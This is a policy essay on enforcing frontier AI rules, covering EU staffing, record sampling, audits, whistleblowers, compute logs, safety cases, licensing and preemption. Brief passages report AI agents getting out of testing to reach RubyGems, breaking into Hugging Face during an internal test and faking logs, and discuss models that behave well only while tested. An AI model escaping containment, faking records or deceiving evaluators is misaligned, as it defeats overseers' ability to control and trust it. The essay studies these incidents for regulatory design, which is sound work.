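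According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A missing report on a known event is about as easy to prove as any breach in this field. But the Commission had no power to fine anyone in May, so OpenAI could argue that it can't be punished now for an earlier failure.

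It is also unsettled whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act as product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and saw no consensus on unreleased models. If a court ruled that the Act does not cover them, the Commission could lose its powers over the tests in which these incidents happened.

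Staffing is a more immediate limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety across the whole office at 40. Suppose a third of the 36 do hands-on testing and a serious evaluation takes four people six weeks. With 44 working weeks a year, they could finish 22 evaluations annually. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, and developers update them often.

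### Who chooses the records

A small team can't read everything a developer writes, but it can learn a lot from a random sample:

> Chance of finding at least one breach = 1 − (1 − share of records showing a breach)^(number of records checked)

If 5 percent of a company's records show a breach and an inspector picks 45 at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90 percent. This holds whether the company has 2,000 records or 2 million, so a small random sample is usually enough to detect common breaches.

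Checking a random sample of records works much less well when breaches are rare. If only 1 percent of records show a breach, an inspector who reads 45 records has a 36 percent chance of finding one, and needs to read 230 for a 90 percent chance. If only one record in 1,000 shows that a company hid a dangerous test result, a sample of 45 will contain it 4.5 percent of the time. Inspectors can also miss breaches in the records they read. If they recognise only half of them, a 90 percent chance of finding a breach falls to about 68 percent.

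All of these figures assume that the inspector chooses the records. A company with 1,000 records, 50 of them incriminating, can hand over 45 of the 950 clean ones, and the chance of finding a breach drops to zero. Letting the inspector choose from a list that the company drew up only partly solves this. If the company leaves 40 of the 50 incriminating records off the list, the inspector can truthfully report that the sample was random, but a sample of 45 has about a 38 percent chance of including any of the remaining ten.

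The list of safety tests has to exist before the company knows their results. A statute could require developers to number each test when it starts and send the regulator the list of numbers every week. The regulator would later pick numbers at random and ask for the results. A company that couldn't produce the results of test 417 would have committed a breach that anyone could prove, whatever the test had found. The regulator could also compare the list with the company's computing logs, since a test that ran on the company's chips but never got a number would appear only in the logs.

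### Inspecting the model

Officials with access to a model don't have to rely on what the company wrote about it. The rules for this access came into force on 10 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces them. The Commission can ask for the connection customers use, or for internal access, source code, the model's weights and the machines that run it. It can ask for as much access as the company's own staff have, or more.

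The Commission can also tell a company to switch off logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see which questions the evaluators asked and adjust the model's answers before the next round. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach. The rules specifically mention keeping a model off the market, which suggests their drafters expected the Commission to act before release. But implementing rules can't extend the Act, so they don't settle the dispute over models in testing.

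Buying access as an ordinary customer is cheaper and needs no permission, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that it reveals little about how the company trained the model. Test results are weaker evidence when a model can tell that it is being tested, no matter who runs the tests.

### Outside auditors and the limits of their scope

Auditors can supply the expertise that a 36-person unit lacks. Their independence depends on who appoints and pays them, and on who decides what they may examine and publish. New York employers who commissioned bias audits could decline to publish the results. An auditor who needs the next contract also has a reason not to displease the client.

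Under the EU rules, the Commission appoints the experts. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert had a contract with one during at least the previous 12 months. Companies can object to an appointment. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them gained their experience by working with the developers. If the Commission applied the independence test very strictly, it would exclude some of the best evaluators.

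The 2026 inquiry at OpenAI shows what a capable outside team can do and how much its scope matters. Two METR researchers and a Redwood Research researcher contracted by METR worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the investigators' summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. Their report described the faked logs, which outsiders without their access could not have seen.

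TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that the investigators' remit left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's response. A regulator would want to know about the response because reporting deadlines depend on when the company discovered what had happened. The earlier incidents matter too, since a developer that had already seen the same behaviour would find it harder to claim surprise. Even if the investigators did everything they set out to do, their report couldn't show whether OpenAI had met its legal duties.

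They also had far more evidence than they could read. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three researchers had worked all six days, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 items a day. They write in their published account that, except where they state otherwise, OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions. They were right to disclose this, and it is reassuring, but readers cannot verify it.

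A drafter can address most of these problems in the statute. The regulator, not the company, should choose the auditor from an approved list, with companies paying into a common fund. The statute should set a minimum scope for the audit, covering at least the period before an incident and the company's response to it. Auditors should send the regulator their full report before the company edits the public version, and list anything they asked for and didn't get, so that a refusal also becomes evidence.

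### Employees and customers who complain

If breaches are rare, an employee who tells an official which record to ask for helps more than a random sample would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes as simple, well established and ready to use, but considers their effectiveness uncertain because it depends on how many people took part in a violation and how loyal they are.

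The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how the chance that someone reports a breach depends on how many people know about it. If each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent when 20 people know and 23 percent when five know. A company can therefore reduce its risk of being reported by telling fewer people. Colleagues also influence one another, so the real chances may be lower than the formula suggests.

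Whistleblowing works best against breaches that need a large team, such as an undeclared training run, and worst when two people quietly decide to test a model less thoroughly. SB 53 adds to the problem because its narrow whistleblower provisions give less protection to an engineer outside the safety team who notices something, although other employment laws may help.

The EU offers an anonymous whistleblower tool to people with a professional connection to AI companies. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out a separate complaints procedure for companies that build products on someone else's model and think its developer has broken the AI Act. These companies have to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

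These companies will notice missing documentation first, because they need it for their own compliance. They are unlikely to know whether the developer tested the model for weapons-related abilities. Many also depend on the developer for a service they can't quickly replace. Since complaints aren't anonymous to the Commission, a small firm may worry that its supplier will guess who complained. So a low number of complaints is as poor a sign of compliance here as it was in New York.

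### Records of computing use

Computing records are harder to fake than written assessments because inspectors can check them against electricity bills and invoices. Inspectors can use the records to find out whether a company carried out a training run before notifying anyone, or put a model to use before finishing its safety tests, but not whether the tests were any good.

The records also cover only the chips that the authority knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined proposals for international AI agreements and found that the search for hidden chips would be the first check to stop working as dangerous models needed less computing power. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them. Satellites reliably detect data centres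 above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

A data centre of that size can do harm. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 290.

This is a serious problem for a treaty between rival governments. It is less serious for a regulator supervising a few companies, because an American or European developer would have to hide its electricity bills, its cloud contracts and several hundred employees. The company could cheat much more easily in other ways, for example by reporting its total computing truthfully but lying about what it was used for.

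### Why the weakest check matters most

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, an inspector must separately establish that a developer trained its models as declared, that those models pass the required tests, that known data centres did nothing undeclared, and that no large data centre is hidden. The whole system is "only as robust as its weakest completion of a subgoal", because a developer that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to get it caught.

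Suppose an authority would detect a false training declaration 90 percent of the time, undeclared work in a known data centre 80 percent of the time, and a dishonest safety test 20 percent of the time. A calculating company will cheat on the test, where it faces a 20 percent chance of detection. Spending the whole budget on raising detection of false declarations to 99 percent would not change that chance, but raising detection of dishonest tests to 40 percent would double it.

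This is a rule of thumb. According to the study, a company could cheat by spreading small violations over several areas, which the rule doesn't cover. Real companies also don't know exactly how likely an inspector is to catch them, and some breaches happen through carelessness rather than calculation. A strong check catches careless companies even when another check is weak.

The rule matters most for duties that need several kinds of evidence. A duty to follow a published safety framework might require a company to test a model at set points in training, add safeguards if the results are bad, and report incidents. Computing logs can show whether the tests ran on time, but not whether the testers tried hard. Even excellent logs do little to enforce the duty if nobody examines the tests.

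The best remedy is a second source of evidence for the weakest part of enforcement. If an auditor has a 20 percent chance of catching a dishonest test and a whistleblower has a 30 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 44 percent, provided the two are independent. An auditor who reads only the documents the company gave the regulator will miss whatever the company left out, so the audit doesn't provide a second source of evidence.

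A case can also be harder to win when the authority needs several kinds of evidence to prove a single breach, as it does under SB 53's deception category. A drafter can avoid this by making each element a separate duty. Failing to run a scheduled test, failing to keep its results and failing to act on them would then be three breaches, and the authority could win on the first without proving the last.

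### Whether AI will make checking cheap

Checking is expensive mainly because skilled people have to do it, and AI might change that. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that future AI systems will cheaply run safety evaluations, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and file disclosures. They disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both propose "automatability triggers", clauses that bring a duty into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable cost. Lawmakers could pass a strict rule now without immediately burdening start-ups.

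The argument is convincing for paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, and AI already does much of that work reasonably well. They accept that other costs will remain. For a frontier developer, the largest burden of a strict rule is often the delay to a release, which automation reduces only if it makes the tests themselves faster. Someone would also have to decide when the trigger's condition was met, and the developers would know the most about it but have a reason to say it had not been met.

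O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that a company's proper use of compliance software could count as evidence that it complied. That would make a breach easier to prove, because an inspector could check the logs to see whether the software was running, much as port inspectors checked tankers for ballast tanks. But the company could switch the software off between inspections or not use it on certain models. Volkswagen did something similar with its emission controls.

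Lower compliance costs don't automatically make compliance cheaper to check, and they can make checking harder. A regulator that used to get a 40-page risk assessment may get 4,000 pages. A long, careful document no longer shows that somebody spent time on the problem, and AI can write a plausible record of a test that nobody ran. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore say that regulators need to automate their own work as well.

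Regulators could gain a lot by doing so. At the company with 1,000 records, 50 of which show a breach, an official who read 45 at random would find two or three of the breaches on average. If an AI system first read all 1,000, caught 60 percent of the breaches and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the clean records, the official would get 49 records, 30 of them showing breaches. That is more than ten times as many breaches for about the same amount of reading. Three investigators with 70,000 messages and six days would benefit even more.

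Automated reading helps only with records that the regulator has. It can't find the 40 files that a company left off its list, so automation makes it more important to secure complete records and access to the models. Regulators also have to choose whose AI to use, since the companies that make the most capable systems are the ones under inspection. An official who searched OpenAI's files with an OpenAI model would be relying on the company to find its own breaches. Running an open-weight model on government computers would avoid that, although the best of these models are some months behind the most capable systems.

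## Making the company prove safety before it acts

Even with full access to a company's records, an authority will often find the evidence about a model's danger inconclusive. The burden of proof then determines who loses. Under a duty of care, the authority loses and the model stays on sale. Lawmakers can reverse this by forbidding an act, such as releasing a model, until the company has shown that the act is safe. The duty stays strict, and a company breaches it by acting without that proof.

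### One duty written two ways

> A developer shall not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of helping someone make a biological weapon.

> A developer shall not release a model until the regulator has accepted its evidence that the model does not create such a risk.

If a rule bans the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, an official who suspects a breach has to prove that the risk was unreasonable, which is usually difficult. If the rule instead bans the release of any model the regulator has not accepted, the official needs the release date and a list of accepted models.

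When a company must prove safety first, the regulator still has to judge the risk, but does so before release. Any gap in the evidence counts against the company, which is best placed to fill it. If the company challenges a refusal, an American court would normally ask whether the regulator had reasonable grounds, which is much easier to show than that the model is dangerous.

Suppose ten models are ready for release. Three are proven safe, one is proven dangerous, and the evidence on the other six is inconclusive. One of those six is dangerous, but nobody can tell which. If officials must prove a model dangerous to stop it, nine go on sale, including a dangerous one. If developers must prove a model safe to release it, three go on sale, and developers hold back five harmless models along with the two dangerous ones. If each needless delay costs $500 million, the five delays cost $2.5 billion.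 The stricter rule pays for itself if the undetected dangerous model had more than a one-in-400 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage.

The second wording is easy to enforce only for acts that outsiders can see, such as a public release. A company could train a model or use it internally without permission, and officials would need computing records to find out. A licence for releases alone would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

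### How a safety case works

The usual way to present such proof is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. For a frontier model, the process might go like this:

1. The developer makes a specific claim, for example that members of the public cannot get useful help with a biological weapon from the model through the company's website.
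2. The developer gives an argument that breaks the claim into parts. The model refuses such requests, filters catch the ones it fails to refuse, staff ban customers who keep trying, and nobody can steal the weights and run the model without its filters.
3. The developer attaches evidence to each part, such as testers' results, filter logs and a report on security.
4. The reviewer looks for ways in which the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. The developer then answers, adds safeguards or narrows the claim.

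At the last step, a reviewer can use simple arithmetic to judge the test results. Suppose testers tried 300 times to get past the filters and failed every time. A filter that lets through 1 percent of attempts would produce that result about 5 percent of the time, so the reviewer can rule out failure rates much above 1 percent, but not 1 percent itself. An attacker who tries 100 times against that filter has a 63 percent chance of getting through. To support a claim of one failure in 100,000 attempts, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success, and they would have to be as inventive as real attackers.

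In a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments a developer could make, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, and that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. The argument from inability works well for weak models but stops working as models improve. Arguments about controls depend on tests like the one above. Trustworthiness is the hardest to show, because a deceptive model might behave well only while it is being tested.

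For example, a reviewer might be 80 percent sure that a model is honest and want to be 99 percent sure. The evidence then has to be about 25 times as likely to come from an honest model as from a deceptive one. If a deceptive model would pass a test half the time and an honest one always would, each pass doubles the odds that the model is honest, so five passes would be enough if the tests were independent. They probably aren't, because a deceptive model that recognises one test is likely to recognise the others. If it would recognise and pass them all, the passes are not evidence of honesty.

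Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, an honest reviewer would have to refuse every such model, and a licensing law would work as a ban. Westover instead expects commercial pressure to lead reviewers to accept weak arguments, so that companies carry on dangerously with official approval.

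A British air force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after contractors had completed a safety case that should have identified the hazard. The official inquiry found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the contractor had left more than 40 percent of the hazards unresolved. Reviewers of AI models could easily make the same assumption about a model whose predecessors caused no disaster.

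### Drug approval after 1938 and 1962

In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, killing more than 100 people. No law required the company to test the product for safety. Officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The company could start selling if officials did not object within 60 days, a period they could extend. Companies therefore had to produce the evidence, but they still did not need the FDA's explicit approval.

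The weakness became clear in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, and each finding restarted the review period. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. A less persistent reviewer could have let thalidomide onto the market by missing a deadline.

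The 1962 amendments required the FDA to approve each drug before sale, so a company could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had not objected. Companies also had to show in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. The agency then had experts reassess drugs it had cleared for safety alone since 1938, and by 1984 it had found about 30 percent of some 3,400 products ineffective. Evidently, many companies had not proved that their drugs worked when no one required them to.

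The manufacturer of thalidomide gave it to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed research while its application to sell the drug was pending, and some American children were born with defects as a result. The 1938 drug law controlled sales much more tightly than trials, and Congress later tightened the rules on trials too. An AI law that covers releases but not internal use would leave a similar gap.

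Drug reviewers have an advantage over AI reviewers because they can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, while no AI developer can run a trial that measures how often its model causes catastrophes.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have a problem closer to that of AI developers, because crashes are too rare to measure in trials. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires them to show that any failure capable of destroying an airliner is "extremely improbable", which under its guidance means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can fly a new design for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from tests of parts and from assumptions about how pilots will respond. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model.

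The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its safety checking because it has too few engineers to do it all. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was close to stalling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct it if it activated by mistake. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far, but key FAA certification engineers told government investigators that they had not known about the change. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

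Delegated review contributed to the 737 MAX crashes by leaving the FAA with the power to refuse approval but too little knowledge to use it. It was not the only cause. The design was bad, and Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the MCAS flight-control software. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39 percent of responding employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do these checks.

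An AI regulator will probably have to delegate too. The 737 MAX is another reason for the regulator to choose who does the checking, and it also suggests that an approval should not survive a change to the product:

An approval covers only the model, safeguards and uses that the developer described. It lapses if the developer changes any of them without the regulator's agreement.

A company would need new approval for significant changes to its filters. Otherwise, it could get approval with strict filters and loosen them the following week. Developers change their filters constantly, so the regulator would have to list minor changes that need only a notice.

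### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The United States has no licensing law for frontier models, but the government recently stopped a company from offering them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" for government access to frontier models before release. Just Security notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing, which the administration could not lawfully have created without authority from Congress.

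On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers whom the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure, and that the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

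Several observers with different politics concluded that the supposedly voluntary order had become compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it had created an involuntary preapproval system, and an October Lawfare analysis called the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it.

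The measure was quick to enforce because the government did not have to prove in court that the models were dangerous before Anthropic withdrew them. But a burden of proof is useful only if the company knows what it has to prove, and Anthropic had no published criteria to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and raises the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic over an earlier dispute about military uses of its models. Nobody can rule that out while the criteria are secret. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, though not in this way, and a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI calls for legislation to replace such improvised powers.

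### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a formal version of this power two days before the withdrawal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted the government to block or reverse releases that failed high safety standards. OpenAI's proposal from the same period was weaker. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

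The plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) goes further, covering training and internal use as well as releases. It has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to the details quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the government could block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public" under a well-defined administrative process.

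Read literally, that blocking power would require officials to show that there is an unacceptable risk. The pacing principle comes closer to putting the burden of proof on the developer. Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go ahead "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", so a developer above a threshold would presumably have to show those improvements.

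OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing safety thresholds partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would commit not to cross a threshold until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that using loss this way has drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems, so a model can become more dangerous while its loss stays the same. The milestone is harder to check than the threshold because, unlike loss, a company's understanding of a model isn't a number.

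The speed limit would avoid the need for proof of safety. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. To avoid disputes over "significantly", a drafter could apply the wait to every newly trained model unless the company showed that the model was no more capable than the last one.

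*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day version of the wait. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during that time, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments. A six-week evaluation would fit within a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one.

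These arrangements differ mainly in what happens when nobody can tell whether a product is safe.

| Arrangement | What the company must show | What happens if nobody can tell | What proves a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Nothing in advance | The model stays on sale | Expert evidence of carelessness |
| 1938 drug law | Safety | Sales start after the deadline unless officials object | Sales without an application |
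| 1962 drug law | Safety and effectiveness | The drug stays off the market | Sales without approval |
| June 2026 withdrawal | Nothing the government had published | The government's order stands | Offering the model despite the order |
| Amodei's waiting period | Nothing | The company waits, then goes ahead | Logs that show early use |

### California's proposed moratorium

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package would also strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans. State Senator Jerry McNerney's moratorium bill is separate from the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit computing for research. The bills have only begun the legislative process. Focal News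 calls the moratorium a temporary pause but does not give its length or the condition for ending it.

The condition for ending the pause would determine whether the bill shifts the burden of proof to companies or only delays them. If the pause ends on a fixed date, a company only has to wait, whatever it has learned about safety. If it ends when a company satisfies published criteria, the bill becomes a licensing law with a very strict starting point. Representative Ro Khanna's planned federal ban would last until federal safeguards exist, so a company could not end it by having excellent safeguards of its own.

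### Objections to requiring permission

Delay is a drawback of licensing. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs, although critics replied that the number was already falling. RANE argues that federal limits on frontier models threaten to slow American innovation. A statute can reduce the delay by setting deadlines and letting a developer release a model to a few vetted users first.

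Delaying one activity may slow the whole field very little. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait before new models assist research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These model outputs are highly uncertain and assume that the wait covers every small improvement. They suggest that such a rule would burden developers less than they might fear, but also gain less time than its supporters might hope.

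A shortage of expertise makes delay worse. If 40 models a year need review and an office can examine 22, roughly what the EU's 36-person team might manage, the other 18 would go on sale unexamined under the 1938 drug rule. Under the 1962 rule they would wait, adding nearly ten months of work to the backlog every year. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund faster reviews, and frontier developers could easily afford to do the same. However, an agency that depends on fees may become too eager to please the companies paying them. Lifland expects officials to make many contested judgments but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

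Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the AI race. A leading developer benefits if its methods become the test that rivals must pass. The plan partly answers this by covering only companies at or near the frontier, so small start-ups would not need a licence. It does less for a newcomer about to reach the frontier, which would have to satisfy reviewers who trained at the established companies. Regulators can reduce the established companies' advantage by publishing the criteria and accepting any method that meets them.

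Companies could also use approval as a defense against lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

The danger of arbitrary refusals is harder to remove. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration standing between a developer and its revenue could extract concessions, including on what a model may say. A drafter can limit this:

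> The regulator may refuse approval only on a ground listed in this Act, and must publish its reasons within 60 days. It may not impose conditions unrelated to those grounds. The developer may appeal to a court.

The clause would have made the June withdrawal much harder to carry out without an explanation. It can't remove discretion, because a ground such as "inadequate evidence that the controls work" still requires judgment, and a hostile official could always find some evidence inadequate. Written reasons would at least let a court compare how the regulator treated different companies.

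Licensing one country's developers may also help their rivals abroad, as RANE fears with China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This is plausible for companies that follow the leader, but not for a rival that can advance on its own. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 60-day wait fits within that lead, but the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary do not, so Lifland wants an international agreement.

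A licensing requirement can cover foreign companies that sell in the country, just as imported drugs need FDA approval. Open-weight models are harder to license because customers can download them from a server abroad and run them on their own computers. If a regulator later refused approval, it could not recall those copies.

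## Starting with a modest rule and tightening it

Few legislatures will pass a licensing law for AI models at the first attempt, so many lawmakers accept duties to publish and report, and hope to add stricter ones later. They think a weak rule that works well makes a stronger one more likely, while critics think it makes one less likely because legislators who have passed something feel they have dealt with the problem.

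A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on who is right. Suppose a modest rule cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percent and a strict one would cut it by 40 percent. Legislators who hold out for the strict rule have a 30 percent chance of passing it, so they can expect a cut of 12 percent. If they pass the modest rule first:

> Expected cut = 5% + chance of passing the strict rule later × 35%

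This matches the 12 percent if the chance of tightening the rule later is 20 percent. If the modest rule lowers that chance to 15 percent, passing it was a mistake, even if every company obeys it. If it raises the chance to 40 percent, the expected cut is 19 percent. The modest rule's effect on later politics can easily outweigh its direct effect.

### How a modest rule can lead to a stronger one

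After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom convened a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices, because they know most about their models, and publish evidence for others to check. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 along these lines three weeks later. Legislators removed the independent audits, so the enacted law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they publish.

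Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 in a Carnegie report as a source of evidence for later laws. They expect California to need better evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. In the law's first year, though, the most important evidence, about the Hugging Face break-in, came from the companies involved and from outside investigators. SB 53's main contribution was the state's conclusion that the break-in was not reportable, which showed legislators which words in the law to change.

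A modest law also gives officials practice. Staff who have spent a year reading safety frameworks can tell a thin one from a serious one, and will be better prepared to run an approval system. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's writers, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. But experts can also leave for better-paid jobs. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI.

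Legislators also have to settle only once which agency is in charge. In July 2025 Wiener's bill sent incident reports to the attorney general, and the final version sends them to the emergency office. Anyone who adds a duty now can skip that argument and those over the compute threshold and the definition of a developer. When OpenAI wanted stricter rules in August 2026, it could simply ask for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

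### How a modest rule can block a stronger one

A modest law gives politicians an answer when something goes wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, Newsom's spokesperson responded to criticism of the 2024 veto by pointing to SB 53. But only nine days after Mission Local published that response, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules.

Campaigners who work on a weak bill also have less time to work on a strong one. This loss is small when no strong bill is under consideration, as in California in 2025, and when supporting the weak one takes only a public statement.

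A modest rule can also end up blocking stricter ones. Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption, so Congress could copy a state's cautious first attempt and forbid every state to go further. In February 2026 Wiener recommended SB 53 as a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A national minimum based on SB 53 would extend protection to states that have none, but if it were also a maximum, California could not fix its own definition of an incident. SB 53 already restricts California's cities in this way, because one of the late changes listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee overrides local regulation of frontier models.

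Finally, a rule can become hard to change because it suits the companies that shaped it. Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as turning the leading developers' voluntary commitments into law, and Anthropic supported the bill. Established companies were therefore already doing much of what it required, and they have reason to resist a replacement built on different methods. The Carnegie report, which favours the approach, warns that California's early design choices will shape how the state manages risk "for years to come".

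But companies don't always defend the weaker rule. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become the national standard. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. The same article quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, noting that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Drafters should expect a company's position to change again when its interests change.

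### Federal preemption as of December 2026

No federal statute overrides state frontier AI laws. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Trump administration has since tried other routes, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out:

- In December 2025 an executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.
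- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. The administration can still make a state law expensive to keep by suing over it or withholding money. Even so, many states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the executive order, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

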